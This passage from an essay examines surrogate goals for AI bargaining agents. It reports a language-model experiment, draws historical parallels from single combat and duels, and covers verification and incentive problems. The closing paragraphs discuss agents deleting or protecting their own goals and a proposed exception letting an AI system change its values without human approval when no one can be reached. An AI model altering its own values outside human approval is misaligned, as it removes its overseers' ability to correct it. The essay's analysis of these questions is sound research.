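Fine-tuning matched the original responses best. The three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse.

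A surrogate goal should also leave the rest of the agent's behavior alone. For example, it should not make the agent campaign against artists who burn banknotes. To test this, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned in writing first and by more than 10 when it did not. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus noticeably worse at standard tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. On balance, the researchers prefer the three-step method.

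That method works partly by withholding information from the model. The prompt that asks for a decision contains the translated threat but does not mention surrogate goals, so its decision cannot take into account that refusing would not harm its user.

The experiment used models from 2023 and early 2024, which needed coaching. Some gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones until the researchers told them not to. Others seemed likely to refuse every threat, which would have made the test trivial. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The choices were also simpler than real ones. For example, Bob could answer negative ads with positive ads, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

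A more important limitation is that no one took the role of Alice, the rival making the threat. The study shows that an agent can be made to treat two threats alike, which the design requires, but not whether a rival would believe this and choose the harmless threat.

### Single combat and counting coup as precedents

The Center on Long-Term Risk names two precedents, single combat and counting coup. Single combat looks like a simulated war, since two champions fight in place of two armies. Counting coup, in which a warrior touches an enemy instead of killing him, looks like a threat carried out on a surrogate. But a surrogate goal would need the touched warrior to respond somewhat as if he had been killed, and Plains warriors did not leave the field when they were touched. Single combat is therefore the closer match, although it mostly failed.

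The main weakness of combat between champions was that a champion's victory revealed little about the war. When two funnel-web spiders shake a web, they learn which is heavier, and the lighter one leaves. After the champions fought at Thyrea, neither Sparta nor Argos had reason to back down. A simulation of both whole armies would reveal more, but it would need honest information about troops and plans. In 1904, Japan could not have entered its war plan into a simulation shared with Russia unless Russia could be kept from seeing it. And if one side suspects the other of inflating its numbers, it will no longer expect the simulation to match the war and will have no reason to accept it.

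Surrogate goals don't require a forecast of a fight, but the harmless threat must stay about as easy to make, and as persuasive, as the harmful one. Baumann warns that this balance can shift, since better mining could make platinum spheres easy to produce. He suggests choosing a surrogate whose vulnerability rises and falls with that of the original goal, though such a surrogate may be hard to find.

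Even a perfect simulation leaves the loser's army intact, so the loser can still refuse to accept the result. In an English trial by battle over land, the loser gave up the land because a sheriff could hand it to the winner. The Philistines fled after Goliath lost, although his terms required them to submit. The designs meet the compliance condition by assuming that agents can bind themselves to the result. That is plausible if the prize is money in an account that the two programs control. If the prize is a province with soldiers in it, someone has to order the soldiers to leave, and they have to obey.

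The difficulty with a surrogate goal arises before any threat is carried out, because Bob's agent has to keep giving in to a threat that cannot hurt Bob. After a threat is carried out, nobody has to hand over anything.

Both sides must also be able to check what the other has promised and what has happened. In pistol duels, seconds measured the ground and loaded the pistols. But when Peter of Aragon and Charles of Anjou were due to fight at Bordeaux in 1283, each declared that the other had failed to appear. The programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues study can read each other exactly, including how each would have bargained against a different opponent. Real agents may not be able to do this. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) examines less demanding promises, whose breach is visible in the play itself, such as a promise of disarmament, which is a promise not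 to take certain actions.

Surrogate goals are hard to verify. People usually infer what someone values from what they spend effort on, but a good surrogate goal requires no effort until someone makes a threat. Baumann therefore finds a tension between making the goal believable and keeping it from interfering with other goals. The three-step method, for example, interfered least with the models' other behavior, so a rival watching from outside would have had the least evidence of the surrogate goal and would have had to inspect the agent itself.

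### Will the demands stay the same?

When disputes do less harm, people may ask for more. Under Icelandic arbitration, Hafliði could set as large a fine as he liked but could not take Þorgils's estate. Hvamm-Sturla, though, asked for 240 cows for a cut face when his opponent let him set the compensation. Less harmful disputes may also bring more claimants. English land courts required a writ and a witness, which kept out at least some baseless claims. A Norse duelist needed neither and could reportedly live off other men's farms.

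Both problems affect surrogate goals. Bob loses an average of $210 per threat to burn money and $360 per threat to run ads, so he is worse off once threats become more than about 1.7 times as common. Baumann points out that a careless choice of surrogate could attract extortionists, because threatening to make a platinum sphere is legal, unlike threatening to kill someone.

Burned money does Bob no harm, so he too might be tempted to cheat, by telling his agent to give in to threats to burn money only 20 percent of the time, as in the last row of the table. Alice would then lose money on average by making those threats. If the agent still gives in to threats of ads 70 percent of the time, she will go back to making those instead, and the surrogate goal will have achieved nothing.

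The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two tests for whether an agent is taking advantage of a substitute in this way:

- Participation independence means that the agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had refused to take part in the substitute.
- Foreknowledge independence means that it demands what it would have demanded if it had known, before setting its demands, that the other side would refuse.

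An agent can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose A's owner expects most rivals to accept simulated wars, and so builds an agent that demands 60 of the 100 from participants and refusers alike. If the owner had known that B would refuse, the agent would have demanded only 50. B demands 45, so the two would have reached a deal. The owner's expectation of simulated wars instead leads the agent to demand 60, and the two fight a real war because B never agreed to a simulated one.

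Participation independence protects a party that is deciding whether to join, because joining cannot make its opponent demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the case for also requiring foreknowledge independence less settled, though the example suggests that this second property matters a lot while some agents still refuse to take part. It may also require an agent to adopt the surrogate goal before its bargaining policy is set. An agent that already treats burned money as a loss has a reason to bargain as cautiously as before, but an owner who sets the policy first, knowing that the losses will be harmless, does not.

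Vojta Kovařík, whose 2021 critique the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among the main writings on surrogate goals, thinks the usual framing of the theory is unrealistic because it assumes the arrangement comes as a surprise, after everyone has chosen an agent and fixed its instructions. The improvement is guaranteed in that case, but people who know that such arrangements exist can choose more aggressive agents. Stubborn agents will also spread without anyone intending it if owners keep the agents that earn the most and stubbornness no longer reduces earnings much. Similarly, the share of Hawks in the Hawk–Dove game rises when injuries matter less.

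Oesterheld accepts that agents must bargain as if the substitute did not exist, but thinks this is sometimes achievable. An agent might adopt a surrogate goal and then make all its later decisions with that goal in place. Or two clients might send lawyers to negotiate and pay them according to the substitute game, so that a lawyer loses income from a clash that does not harm the client. The lawyer then has a financial reason to ignore a client who asks for a tougher line. Oesterheld concedes that the client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer in the first place.

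Another reply is that Bob should commit to yielding as readily as he would have without surrogate goals, and build an agent that keeps the commitment. Kovařík agrees that this would work, but doubts that anyone can say what Bob would have done if nobody had thought of surrogate goals. This seems to me the hardest part of the problem. The objection is strongest in a market where many owners keep replacing their agents, and weaker in a single negotiation between agents whose instructions are already fixed.

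### Who else pays

A duel between two nobles spared their followers, but the superpowers' proxy wars killed mostly Koreans, Vietnamese, Angolans and Afghans. A simulated war would kill no bystanders, which is probably its greatest advantage. The concessions could still harm outsiders if an agent gives away something its owner's customers or citizens depend on.

Surrogate goals can also fail when other people share the original goal. Baumann considers a woman whose relatives also want her to live. If each of them adopts a different surrogate, an extortionist may still prefer to threaten her life, because that puts pressure on the whole family, while threatening one surrogate puts pressure on only one person. The family could avoid this by adopting a shared surrogate, but people whose goals only partly overlap may not want to.

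In one scheme that Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe, the players sell outsiders a contract that pays its holder when the token game ends badly, and share the proceeds. The buyers make an ordinary bet, taking on some of the risk by choice and at a price they have accepted, whereas villagers in a proxy war are given no such choice.

### Where AI agents may differ from people

A sense of honor made the knights captured in 1351 pay their ransoms, and it also pushed two London attorneys who were friends into a duel. An AI agent has not grown up among people who would despise it for cheating or backing down, so its designers would need to give it another reason to keep promises, but they would also have one less cause of pointless fights to worry about. But an agent built on a language model may still imitate human reactions from its training text. The models that gave in to threats about pineapple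 pizza are a reason not to assume that such agents start out coldly rational.

Software can make a promise easier to inspect. A program could be written to proceed only after reading the other program's instructions, whereas Livy's Romans could only hope that Alba Longa would keep its oath. But firm commitments can also make matters worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before seeing what the other has done. The two demands can't both be met, and neither can be changed.

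Developers can also copy an agent or change the goals of its successor, which people can hardly do to themselves. Baumann's nearest human example of a surrogate goal is the anger some people feel when someone burns their flag. The burning might serve as a surrogate for harm to the country, though he calls this debatable. If thousands of copies run the same program, a rival that catches one cheating has learned something about all of them, which should discourage cheating. But an owner can replace the program overnight, and rivals learn little from a good record if they cannot tell which version they are dealing with.

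An agent that can change its goals can also easily undo a surrogate goal. If it has made itself averse to platinum spheres, it has a reason to delete that aversion or to protect it with another surrogate goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considered a similar idea independently, thought this instability made the idea unworkable. Baumann replies that the agent could also adopt the goal of keeping its new values.

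Developers who want to prevent this kind of tampering might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that this could block surrogate goals at the worst moment, for example after a war between AI systems had left no humans to ask. It suggests an exception letting the system adopt a surrogate goal when it cannot reach anyone.
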